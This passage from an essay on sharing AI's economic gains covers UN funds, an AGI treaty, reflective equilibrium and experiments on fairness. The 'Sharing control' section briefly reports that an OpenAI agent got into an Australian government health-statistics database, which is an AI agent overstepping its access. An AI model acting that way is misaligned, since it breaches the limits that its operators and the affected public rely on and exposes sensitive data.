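Computing power would let countries adapt AI to local languages, crops and diseases. Governments could share a pool of it, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers to use a cloud company's machines. But computing power is of little use without engineers, and only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

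The countries that would have to share AI technology worry that more people could then use it for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Sharing technology could also bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

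A provider can reduce the danger of misuse by keeping the model on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut off users who misuse it. This is the safest way for the provider to share AI, but it also leaves the recipient most dependent, because the provider can cut off a whole country over a political disagreement, such as a vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has come to rely on shared AI could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it.

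### Sharing control

Other countries can have a say in how AI is built only if the companies and governments that control it give up some of that control. These countries also need officials who understand the technology to use that say well. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

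One reason to give outsiders a say is that they share the risks. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly that month, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

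The American government wants to keep control of its AI and maintain its lead. Its science adviser told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Leading countries also have a security reason to be cautious about joint projects, since each government that joins brings more people who could leak the project's secrets.

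French President Emmanuel Macron argued that every region should have its own computing power and models. That would give Europe more independence, but the poorest regions could not pay for it. China has courted developing countries with a World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Joining does not by itself give a country influence over what Chinese companies build.

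### The UN's proposed fund

In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General's 2025 report to the General Assembly proposed a design for it. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions, mostly from governments and philanthropists. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide it. The fund would begin with the countries that have the least computing power, data and expertise, and aim to have a first group of them running their own pilot projects within two to four years.

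Technology companies could add to the fund by donating between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions.

The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable, so a $3 billion fund would provide about $33 million for each. Google spent an estimated $191 million on computing power to train its Gemini Ultra model. The fund could pay to train people and build a modest computing centre in each country, which may be well worth having, but it would not give anyone a share of AI profits. The people abroad would still have 4 until they found ways to earn more with AI. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so a larger fund is possible in principle.

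So far the AI fund is only a plan. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced in Geneva in July 2026. Later that month he said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In late November, EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* still described it as his proposal. A related network for training and exchange is further along, with 27 centres.

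Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to find the money. That will be hard, because aid budgets are shrinking and the UN itself is short of money. In January Guterres warned that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse" (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

### An Intelsat for AGI

In 1964 the United States and other countries founded Intelsat to run communications satellites together. A tentative draft treaty would create a similar organisation to build AGI, ideally as the only project in the world allowed to do so. The founders would be the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the countries essential for making advanced chips, except Taiwan. Other economies could join later, including China, the European Union and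 Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei").

| Who holds the shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
| All countries that keep the treaty's rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Each country's votes are proportional to its shares. Ordinary decisions need a majority, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, which the founders together have with 67%. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought all of the 23% available to them, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all shares instead of two-thirds of the votes.

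The 10% is the most generous part of the plan. Open global investment would let foreigners buy shares, but this plan reserves some for every country that follows the rules, with half split equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. If the project earned the owner's extra 260, the people abroad would receive 4% of it, or 10.4, which would raise each of them from 4 to about 7.5.

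Poor countries would have very little control. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, and if every country took part, even India would get only about 0.9% from the reserved shares. Poor countries could hardly refuse to follow the rules, because countries that broke them would lose all AI-related trade. The founders can bargain because they have something the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Poor countries mostly have no such leverage. Even the founders may not get an agreement as long as the American government rejects global control of AI.

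### Putting compatriots first

Many people think a government should look after its own citizens before it helps anyone else. It taxes them and makes them obey its laws, so it owes them a justification that it doesn't owe to outsiders. Citizens also pay for one another's schools and pensions, and the six workers could reasonably expect their country to protect them when their wages halved. Putting citizens first is also practical, because a government that sends money abroad while its own workers have become poorer may lose the next election to a party that sends none.

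The opposing case is about who owns the gains. A parent may spend her own money on her children, but not somebody else's inheritance. Similarly, if people everywhere have a claim to part of the gains, a government cannot treat all of the gains as belonging to its citizens. Even Nagel, who thought that the demands of equality apply only within a state, accepted "some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings threatened with starvation" (quoted by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh). Putting compatriots first can therefore justify giving them more, but it cannot justify giving nothing to people abroad who live on 4.

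The table shows three ways to divide the same 130 taken from the owner.

| How the 130 is divided | Owner | Each worker | Each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among the seven nationals | 216.6 | 28.6 | 4 |
| Workers' old pay first, then equally among all ten | 205 | 27 | 11 |
| Equally among all ten | 211 | 23 | 17 |

Dividing the money among all ten gives each person 13. Each worker gets 5.6 less than under the national split but still has more than the 20 they earned before AI, and each person abroad gains 13. If welfare is again the logarithm of income, someone would have to count a compatriot's welfare about 3.3 times as much as a foreigner's to prefer the national split. The middle row is a reasonable compromise for people who think the workers' losses come first. Each worker gets only 1.6 less than under the national split, and incomes abroad nearly triple.

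### When other countries refuse to pay

Suppose three rich countries each owe a third of the aid needed to bring people abroad up to a decent minimum, and two of them refuse to give it. Some philosophers think the remaining country still owes only a third, because it is unfair to make one country do the work of others. Others think it owes all of it, because the people abroad need food whoever is at fault.

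The second view is more convincing when the need is urgent and helping requires little sacrifice. If two children are drowning and another bystander walks away, someone who can easily save both should save both. A country with the owner's income could pay the full 6 with less than 2% of that income, which is far from a serious sacrifice.

Duties that go beyond urgent need are easier to limit to a fair share. A country that paid the whole 39 for an equal split while its rivals paid nothing could lose investment to them, and then have less to give. It could instead pay its own part now and promise more if the others join. A duty to compensate for harm does not depend on what others do. If one country's AI lowered incomes abroad from 4 to 3.1, that country would owe each person there the missing 0.9, even if other countries never paid for the harm they caused.

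## The method of testing proposals against considered judgments

The example of the two drowning children tested the rule that nobody owes more than a fair share against a judgment about that case. Reflective equilibrium turns this way of arguing into a procedure.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic. People accept a rule of inference because it fits the particular inferences they find sound, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to abandon. Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to justice.

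### The procedure

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out the basic method as a recipe:

1. Start with the moral judgments you already make.
2. Keep only the considered ones.
3. Propose principles that would account for them.
4. If a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
5. Repeat the fourth step until no conflicts remain.

For the second step, Rawls asked whether a person had the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well, which in practice means adequate information, calm conditions and no personal stake. His earlier *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) also required that the judge feel certain, that everyone concerned have a fair chance to state their side, and that other competent people judge similar cases the same way. The judge had to reach her answer without consciously applying a principle,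 because an answer derived from a principle cannot test it. Normal intelligence was enough, but Rawls wanted judges who could imagine each interest in a conflict as if it were their own.

Some of these filters may remove too much. The handout points out that an outraged person may detect a serious wrong more accurately than a calm one. Carl Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to discarding judgments that people hold with little confidence, since many weak judgments could together outweigh one strong one. The rule against personal stakes is hard to apply to AI, because nearly everyone alive would gain or lose from a real proposal. An imaginary world helps because the reader is not one of the ten people in it.

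Suppose a reader starts with three judgments about that world: the workers should not end up poorer because of AI, the people abroad should get some of the gain, and the owner may stay richer than everyone else. The principle that nobody may end up poorer than before does not guarantee the people abroad any of the gain. Equal incomes of 40 would satisfy the first two judgments but not the third. She then tries requiring both that nobody end up poorer than before and that at least a quarter of the gain go to the poorest. The people abroad would have about 20.7 each, the workers 20 and the owner up to 218, which fits all three judgments.

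She then considers a case in which 30 of the owner's old income of 68 came from a price-fixing cartel that AI has broken up. Her principle would guarantee him that 30, which she finds absurd, so she limits the guarantee to income that people came by fairly.

Sometimes the judgment should change instead. Norman Daniels, a philosopher who developed the method further after Rawls, gives a medical example in his earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it. Many people first think that rationing treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. But everyone grows older while their race stays the same, so a rule that treats the old differently from the young can still treat everyone equally over a whole life. Someone who notices this may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

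When a proposal conflicts with a considered judgment, no formula determines which to revise. The usual advice is to give up whichever seems less convincing after careful thought. In 1951, Rawls suggested looking for an explanation of the mistake, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. A judgment is easier to give up once its holder can see where it went wrong.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

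So far the reader has reached only a narrow equilibrium, in which her principle fits the judgments she started with, apart from minor corrections. A libertarian could start from different judgments, follow the same steps and arrive at Nozick's principle. Neither would have given the other a reason to change principles. Daniels argued in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979) that people who have only judgments and principles to work with cannot get past this point unless they treat the judgments as specially reliable.

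To reach a wide equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and societies. She may abandon many of her original judgments. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but nobody could, so Rawls compared his theory with only a few well-known rivals, chiefly utilitarianism. For AI, the background theories must include economics, since what a principle requires often depends on how owners respond to taxes.

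Daniels also required that the background theories have some independent support. Suppose someone judges that the people abroad should get a share, adopts the principle that everyone has a claim to the gains, and defends it with the theory that AI is the joint product of all humanity. The theory adds nothing to her original judgment if she believes it only because it would give the people abroad a share. But if she believes it because of the history of logic and computing, her principle has a second source of support.

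The requirement also guards against principles that fit the judgments by accident. In the ten-person world, "help the poorest first" and "help foreigners first" send the same money to the same three people. A theory of why poverty matters would support the first rule but not the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, critics think people could rule out such accidents by judging more cases. Here, judging the case of a poor person in the owner's country would be enough. For principles as broad as Rawls's, it makes sense to use both checks.

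### From a proposal to a judgment

A principle about fair divisions can conflict directly with a judgment, because both concern who gets what. To judge the results of a proposal such as a 50% tax on the owner, we must first forecast what people would do under it. The economist John Harsanyi accepted in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that utilitarian verdicts are uncertain because they depend on predictions about the short-run and long-run effects of policies. Any other principle that evaluates policies by their results has the same difficulty.

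Suppose the revenue from the 50% tax goes to the poorest people first. If the owner's income before tax shrinks in proportion to the rate, each of the other nine ends up with 17.1. If it shrinks as slowly as in the fourth-root example, each ends up with about 23.3. Someone who judges that workers should get at least the 20 they had before would reject the tax on the first forecast and accept it on the second, without changing her moral views.

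When a proposal's predicted outcome looks unfair, the forecast may be wrong, or the proposal may be a poor way to carry out a good principle. The outcome counts against a principle only if it satisfies that principle. On the first forecast, a worker's income of 17.1 counts against the difference principle, which is satisfied because 17.1 is the highest floor the tax can provide. It does not count against the principle that nobody should lose from AI, because it violates that principle.

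It therefore helps to ask separately whether it would be fair for each worker to have 17.1, assuming nothing better was possible, and how likely the tax is to have that result. The second question is for economists. The forecast has to cover more than income, including whether the owner could stop the payments.

### The veil of ignorance as part of the method

In Rawls's theory, the veil of ignorance is one device within reflective equilibrium, though it can look like a separate method that derives rules of justice from a choice. Rawls set conditions for a fair choice, worked out what people would choose under them, and compared the result with considered judgments. He was prepared to change the conditions if the result clashed with those judgments.

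Critics complained that this rigs the result. Daniels replies that the veil of ignorance can still add support if its conditions have an independent basis. Rawls derived them from a view of people as free and equal, which someone could accept before forming any opinion about how to divide income.

Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953, before Rawls did, and drew a different rule from it. His chooser assumes that she has the same chance of being any member of society. She then picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which for ten people is

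(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀) / 10

This is average utility, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. Rawls's choosers have no probabilities to use. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position and therefore choose the difference principle.

If welfare is logarithmic and the owner's income shrinks in proportion to the tax rate, Harsanyi's chooser would set the rate at about 41% and Rawls's would set it at 50%. The difference matters little to Harsanyi's chooser. To her, a random place in the society with the 41% rate would be worth as much as a guaranteed income of 20.4, compared with 20.0 at the 50% rate. She would prefer the 50% rate only if she thought her chance of being one of the nine poorer people was above about 95%, rather than the actual 90%.

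Harsanyi thought it irrational to follow maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible result. Under maximin, a person with a dull job offer in New York and a wonderful one in Chicago would have to turn down the Chicago job because the plane there might crash. He also attacked the difference principle with the case of two pneumonia patients and a single dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Giving absolute priority to the worse off means treating the cancer patient, which Harsanyi considered plainly wrong. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor's choice between two patients.

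Rawls warned against relying too much on counterexamples. He thought every theory is probably wrong somewhere, so people should ask which comes closest to the truth overall. Harsanyi answered that a counterexample to a theory's most basic principle does more damage than one to a detail. That seems right, provided the principle was meant to cover the case.

Rawls (1974) also stressed in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for risky choices are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second, so the Chicago example does not defeat them.

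Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. Harsanyi's equal chances express an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare, while Rawls wanted a choice that reflects autonomy and reciprocity. If Moehler is right, whoever designs the veil makes the most important moral choice in doing so, and the veil can't justify that choice. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* also leaves the dispute unsettled, since it finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but treats simple addition as only one of many rules that could be correct.

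The designer must also decide whom the chooser might turn out to be. If the 990 digital minds in the earlier example count, Harsanyi's chooser has a 99% chance of being one of them and will choose rules that suit digital minds. Anyone who doubts that result has to settle the moral status of such minds first, which the veil cannot do.

### Whose judgments count

Most philosophers who use the method start from their own judgments. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that for his purposes only the views of the author and the reader counted. This keeps the work manageable, since one person can see all her beliefs and revise them together. But philosophers are an unusual group, and many have spent years defending a particular theory.

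Rawls later gave up the idea that everyone might reach the same equilibrium. He came to think that people who reason freely about hard questions will always hold different religious and philosophical views. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he looked for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. For example, a follower of Kant, a follower of Mill and a religious believer might all support equal liberty. Rawls expected such a consensus to grow among people who share democratic institutions, but the people who would divide the gains from AI between countries don't share such institutions.

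For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, to learn from their theories as well as their judgments. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this expects too much of public opinion, because most people do not have worked-out principles. Their general and particular views also conflict. In one study she cites, people denied in the abstract that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but tended to say in concrete cases that a more talented person did. In practice, Wolff and de-Shalit mostly fitted people's answers into their existing categories, and added only the ability to communicate in the local language to their list of basic human capabilities.

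Baderin would take only judgments about particular cases from the public, and leave the principles and the balancing to philosophers. She compares members of the public to the independent coders who classify observations in a scientific experiment without knowing what the experimenters hope to find. A philosopher who has long defended sufficiency will find it hard to judge the Left-Behind case independently of that view. The political philosopher David Miller does roughly the reverse of what Baderin proposes, taking principles from public opinion and giving less weight to reactions to cases.

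Baderin would start with the majority's judgment and give it less weight the more people disagree. Philosophers may still overrule the public, but a philosopher who always does so is not using the method seriously. Her proposal is the most promising of these for AI, because the public has few prior commitments to theories about AI.

Relying on the majority's judgment is risky, however, when the people judging have money at stake. If a pollster asked the ten people how to divide the 130 from the owner, the six workers could outvote everyone else and give the people abroad nothing. Baderin suggests looking for patterns that reveal self-interest, such as judgments that depend strongly on social class. For AI, researchers should also check whether the answers depend on nationality.

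Researchers also have to make sure people judge the case as described. Someone told that a tax will raise 82 may assume the owner will dodge it and answer accordingly. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues faced this problem when they asked people about a runaway trolley that can be stopped only by pushing a heavy man into its path. They told people to suspend disbelief, excluded those who said they could not, and adjusted for what the others thought would really happen. Surveys about AI proposals need similar precautions, or their results will mix moral judgments with forecasts.

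### Objections to the method

Richard Brandt argued that making a set of beliefs consistent does not make them true if they were fictions to begin with. A person's confidence in a judgment is no reason to think it true either. We can explain why eyesight is reliable, but defenders of the method have no comparable explanation for moral judgments. Daniels replies that Brandt's alternative has the same problem. Brandt wanted to base morality on the desires people would keep after exposing them to facts and logic, but the upbringing that biases people's judgments also shapes their desires. This reply shows that Brandt's alternative is no better, but it does not answer his doubt about the judgments.

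Peter Singer gives a reason to distrust some considered judgments. Most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, killing one person to save several, but would not push a man in front of it. Singer argues that humans evolved strong feelings about killing at close quarters, which their ancestors could do a million years ago, but not about killing with a switch, which became possible only in the last century or two. He sees no moral importance in that difference. Defenders of the method can treat his explanation as another background theory, and anyone who finds it convincing can give such judgments less weight.

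Careful people can also follow the method and reach conflicting results. T. M. Scanlon advises them to retrace their reasoning to find where they began to disagree, since one of them may then notice a mistake. If neither does, he thinks both views may be equally justified. This is a good answer in philosophy, but a legislature has to choose a single tax rate, so it also needs a fair way to decide.

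The wording and order of cases can change people's judgments. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found such effects among professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, and telling participants to reflect first did not reduce them. A 25% tax on the owner can be described as taking 82 from him or as leaving him with 246, and people may find the tax fairer under the second description. One remedy is to describe each case in several ways and rely only on the judgments that stay the same.

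Joseph Raz complained that the method is empty, because people who use it only end up back in the usual arguments about which moral theory is best. Scanlon accepts most of this, but points out that the method still forbids treating any class of judgments as settled in advance or excluding any class from the start. Even these modest rules are useful for AI proposals. An economist who ranks taxes only by total output has to address the judgment that people abroad deserve something. A campaigner who starts from that judgment has to state a principle and accept what it implies in other cases.

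### Cases nobody has lived through

In 1951 Rawls accepted only judgments about real conflicts, not hypothetical ones. He preferred the kinds of conflict likely to arise in ordinary life, because people have had a chance to think about them. By that standard, nobody has considered judgments about a world where machines do nearly all the work.

Brandt's doubt is therefore most serious here. Baderin cites research on expertise that found people need clear, prompt and repeated feedback to improve at a task. A doctor can see whether her patients recover, but no one, philosophers included, has seen a society live with near-total automation and learned which of their first reactions were wrong.

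Inoue and colleagues discuss the related worry that reactions to bizarre cases reveal little about real problems. They agree with Walsh, a philosopher who defends thought experiments that stay close to the actual problem and do not try to cover every possible world. The case of dividing money between the owner and the workers meets this standard fairly well. Cases about digital minds that can copy themselves without limit do not, so judgments about them deserve less weight.

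Singer's objection is nearly as serious, and it applies even to judgments that have nothing to do with evolution. Many people think an adult who can work should not live at other people's expense. This makes sense when someone else would have to do the work. If machines did it, that reason would no longer apply, though the feeling might remain. By contrast, the judgment that nobody should go hungry in a world of plenty doesn't depend on who does the work. Before using a judgment to test a proposal about automation, people should ask which facts the judgment relies on and whether AI would change them.

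Framing is probably also a greater danger, because people with no experience of a situation have little to go on besides its description. Their answer could then depend on whether the same payment is called a dividend or a handout. Disagreement and emptiness are about as troublesome for familiar taxes as for taxes on AI.

Familiar cases can provide some of the missing experience. Alaskans receive oil money they did not work for, heirs live on the return from capital, and pensioners live on income that other people's work helps to pay for. People have seen how these arrangements turn out. A principle has better support if it fits their judgments about such cases and also has acceptable results under near-total automation than if it rests on imagined cases alone.

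People will also be able to repeat the test, since AI is likely to replace workers in some occupations long before others. This is a reason to prefer proposals that governments can adjust with experience over proposals that permanently fix everyone's share at the start.

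## What people judge to be fair in experiments and polls

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and neither ran an experiment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought one person's reasoning could not settle the question, so for *Choosing Justice* they paid groups of university students to choose a rule for dividing income before the students knew which income they would get.

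### Choosing a floor

The students, in Canada, the United States and Poland, worked in groups of five. They could add rules of their own to a list of four:

- make the lowest income as high as possible (the difference principle, applied to income)
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a floor
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest

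A group that chose a floor or a limit also had to set its size. One practice problem used these yearly household incomes:

| Income class (share of people) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
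| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

The shares come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The difference principle leads to D, and maximizing average income leads to A. An income floor of $14,000 leads to C, and a $15,000 limit on the income gap leads to B. Choosing D over C raises the lowest income by $1,000 but lowers the average by $1,800.

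In the main version, students practised with real money, at $1 for every $10,000 of income, and then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes. If a group agreed unanimously in a secret ballot, its members drew lots for incomes in a distribution that fitted their rule. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about three-quarters chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average without a floor, and only one chose the difference principle. Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes. Most groups wanted to protect the poorest without removing the reward for work. One student hoped to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

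But the floors chosen in North America were low, averaging about $11,000, a little above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. In the practice problem, a floor of $11,000 would have changed nothing, because the poorest class already gets $12,000 in A, the distribution with the highest average. In the ten-person world, where a decent minimum costs 6, a floor a tenth higher, at 6.6, would cost the owner 7.8, or 2.4% of his income, and the displaced workers would get nothing. The Polish groups chose much higher floors, averaging about $19,700.

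Caution does not seem to explain the choice. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), the first report by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey, compared students' willingness to take risks with their support for each rule. It found only one correlation, a weak one of 0.167 between willingness to take risks and support for the difference principle. If people chose that rule because they feared ending up at the bottom, the correlation should have been negative.

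Discussion changed some people's minds. Just before the discussion, 236 of 409 students ranked the floor rule first, and afterwards 287 did. Among 413 students who rated their confidence both times, 100 became more confident in their ranking and 32 became less confident. In ten other groups, the experimenters imposed a floor without any discussion. Overall, rankings in those groups hardly changed, and confidence did not rise.

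Unanimity can hide disagreement, however. All the members started with the same first choice in only five of the 76 unanimous groups, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the decision was usually a compromise for at least some of them. The votes are therefore good evidence of which rule people with different views can accept, but weaker evidence that everyone thought the rule was the fairest. The students also played for small sums, and none of them had to decide what a rich society owes to people outside it.

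### Later experiments behind the veil

Inoue and colleagues cite several later studies that also found support for a floor, but other experiments have given different results. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* used online surveys and found that ordinary people support the difference principle, though for neither Rawls's reasons nor Harsanyi's. It points instead to people's dislike of losses and to how lucky they think they are. In *Decisions behind the veil*, Bruner added fair equality of opportunity to the options and found wide support for both that principle and utilitarianism, though people gave utilitarianism precedence when they had to rank them.

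In an experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), people behind the veil preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Once they learned their own status, those at the top were content, while those at the bottom wanted more equality. The experimenters then changed participants' status over five rounds, and the participants' views changed with it.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from which distributions people could choose. A student who prefers distribution C but can choose only A or D will appear to follow Harsanyi or Rawls. The results don't establish any one rule as the one people choose behind the veil. The changes in people's views after the veil lifts are more informative, because they support Rawls's condition that a person judging fairness should have no stake in the answer.

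### Sufficiency and priority in Japan

In March 2022, Inoue and colleagues compared two principles directly in an online survey of 2,707 people in Japan, a sample that roughly matched the population in age and sex. Each participant saw one of ten cases comparing an unequal society of two people with an equal society that had the same total income. They then marked on a seven-point scale which set of incomes they preferred.

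Each picture also had two lines across it. The lower one, at 2.5 million yen a year, was roughly the income at which people qualify for public assistance. The upper one, at 4 million yen, was the average income in Japan and represented enough to live a healthy and cultured life. The lines correspond to the two thresholds in Huseby's refined version of sufficiency. The ten cases differed in where the incomes fell relative to the lines.

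People generally preferred the equal society, but not always. The table shows two of the cases, with the answer that each principle implies.

| Case | Unequal society | Equal society | Priority favours | Sufficiency favours | More people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-Behind | One person above the upper line, one below the lower | Both above the upper line | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Beverly Hills | Both above the upper line | Both above the upper line | Equal | Neither | Unequal |

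Inoue and colleagues compared the principles across all ten cases by turning each principle into a statistical model that predicts people's answers. The priority model uses the income band of the poorer person in the unequal society and the band of both people in the equal one. The sufficiency model uses whether the inequality crosses either line. Both models also account for participants' age, sex, income, skill with numbers, and the size of the groups they work or study in.

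They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the answers people gave, according to the model at its best fit, and k is the number of values the researchers estimated to fit the model. A lower score is better. The score falls as the model makes the observed answers more probable, and rises by 2 for every extra value estimated. Without this penalty, researchers could always improve the score by adding variables, even ones that matched only chance patterns in one survey.

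An early version of the priority model also included the richer person's income band. Dropping it removed the 2-point penalty for including it but worsened the fit by about 1.7 points, so the score improved slightly, from 9,595.6 to 9,595.4. The best sufficiency model scored 9,598.4.

A gap of 3 points is small. The usual conversion, e^(3.04/2), gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favour of the priority model. Both final models estimate the same number of quantities, so they receive the same penalty, and the gap comes entirely from the priority model's slightly better fit. Each model explains only about 11.5% of the variation in people's answers. Inoue and colleagues therefore conclude only that refined sufficiency does not fit people's judgments better than priority does. This is still a setback for defenders of refined sufficiency, who had appealed to ordinary judgments about cases like these.

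People's reactions to the two lines also fit poorly with sufficiency. They were clearly more likely to prefer equality when the inequality crossed the upper line. The effect of the lower line was less than half as large and could have been due to chance, even though that line marks basic needs. Inoue and colleagues suggest that people in a rich country may treat the upper line as the real minimum.

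The test has weaknesses that matter more than the 3 points. The priority model sorts incomes into bands using the same two lines, so it cannot capture concern for a poorer person within a band. In Holtug's original Left-Behind case, the person left behind has exactly enough, which makes the case a problem for simple sufficiency. In the survey she is below the lower line, so even simple sufficiency supports helping her. The Beverly Hills case does separate the principles, and people's answers to it went against priority.

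Inoue and colleagues suggest that people may have to revise some judgments that seem to support sufficiency, including reactions to the Beverly Hills case. Odds of 4.6 to 1 are a poor reason to revise them. As they explain, the criterion can only rank the models researchers give it, and it may be of no use if all of them fit badly. The study also leaves out the step in which people adjust their judgments and principles to each other. Each participant saw only one case, so nobody could notice a conflict between two of their own answers.

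Both societies in the survey always had the same total income, so the survey cannot show how much of the owner's production people would give up to raise the incomes of the poor.

### Luck and merit across countries

In another group of experiments, people decide whether strangers may keep unequal pay. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians the same choices. Americans accepted significantly more inequality. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck. Whether some money was lost in evening out the pay had almost no effect on their choices.

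*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) worked with the Gallup World Poll to extend the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants made real decisions about other people's money (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). Because they gained nothing either way, their choices meet one of Rawls's conditions better than answers to an ordinary poll do.

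The source of the inequality again mattered much more than the cost of removing it. People disagreed mainly about luck. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, egalitarians accept neither, and libertarians accept both. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but the other two have substantial support in many countries. Norway and China were at opposite ends. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) also report in *Attitudes to inequality* that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country.

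People's judgments of fairness also depend on how they think others became rich. Two meritocrats can disagree about a tax on the rich because one thinks the rich earned their money and the other thinks they were lucky. Across the world, people attribute inequality more to luck than to merit.

The small effect of cost is surprising, since the worry that taxes reduce production is central to the difference principle. But it would be unwise to apply this finding directly to AI, because losing part of a small payment between two strangers is very different from a tax that shrinks the world's income from 400 to 236, as the 50% tax did in the earlier example. The experiments also involve two people who both did some work, so they do not show what people think is owed to someone who had no part in the project, like the three people abroad.

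### Whether AI profits look earned

If the Western results carry over to AI, people's judgments about how to share its profits fairly will depend largely on whether they see them as earned money or as a windfall. AI profits are a mixture of both. An engineer's salary for building a better model resembles the merit case. The return on inherited shares in a chip maker resembles the luck case, as does the rise in value of a field next to a power station.

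What founders and early investors deserve is harder to judge. They chose a risky project and worked on it or paid for it, but even a brave, well-informed bet can pay off mainly through luck. A small difference in skill can also produce an enormous difference in income. If one company is six months ahead of another and takes the whole market, a meritocrat can think it deserves more than its rival but not all the income.

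Of the owner's gain, 60 used to be wages. He did not create that part, though he may have earned something by finding a cheaper way to do the workers' jobs. Of the other 200, he has the strongest claim to the part that would not exist without his decisions. A meritocrat could reasonably let him keep a large reward for the first few years, then tax later returns heavily once they depend mainly on owning machines.

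On this reading, most of the long-run gains are closer to a windfall than to pay for performance. But a libertarian could agree and still let the owner keep all of them, because libertarians do not think luck makes inequality unfair. Convincing the public that AI profits are a windfall would therefore increase support for sharing much more in some countries than in others.

### Choosing rules for an AI assistant

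*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the veil on a decision about AI. The researchers recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Most of the researchers, including Gabriel, worked at DeepMind.

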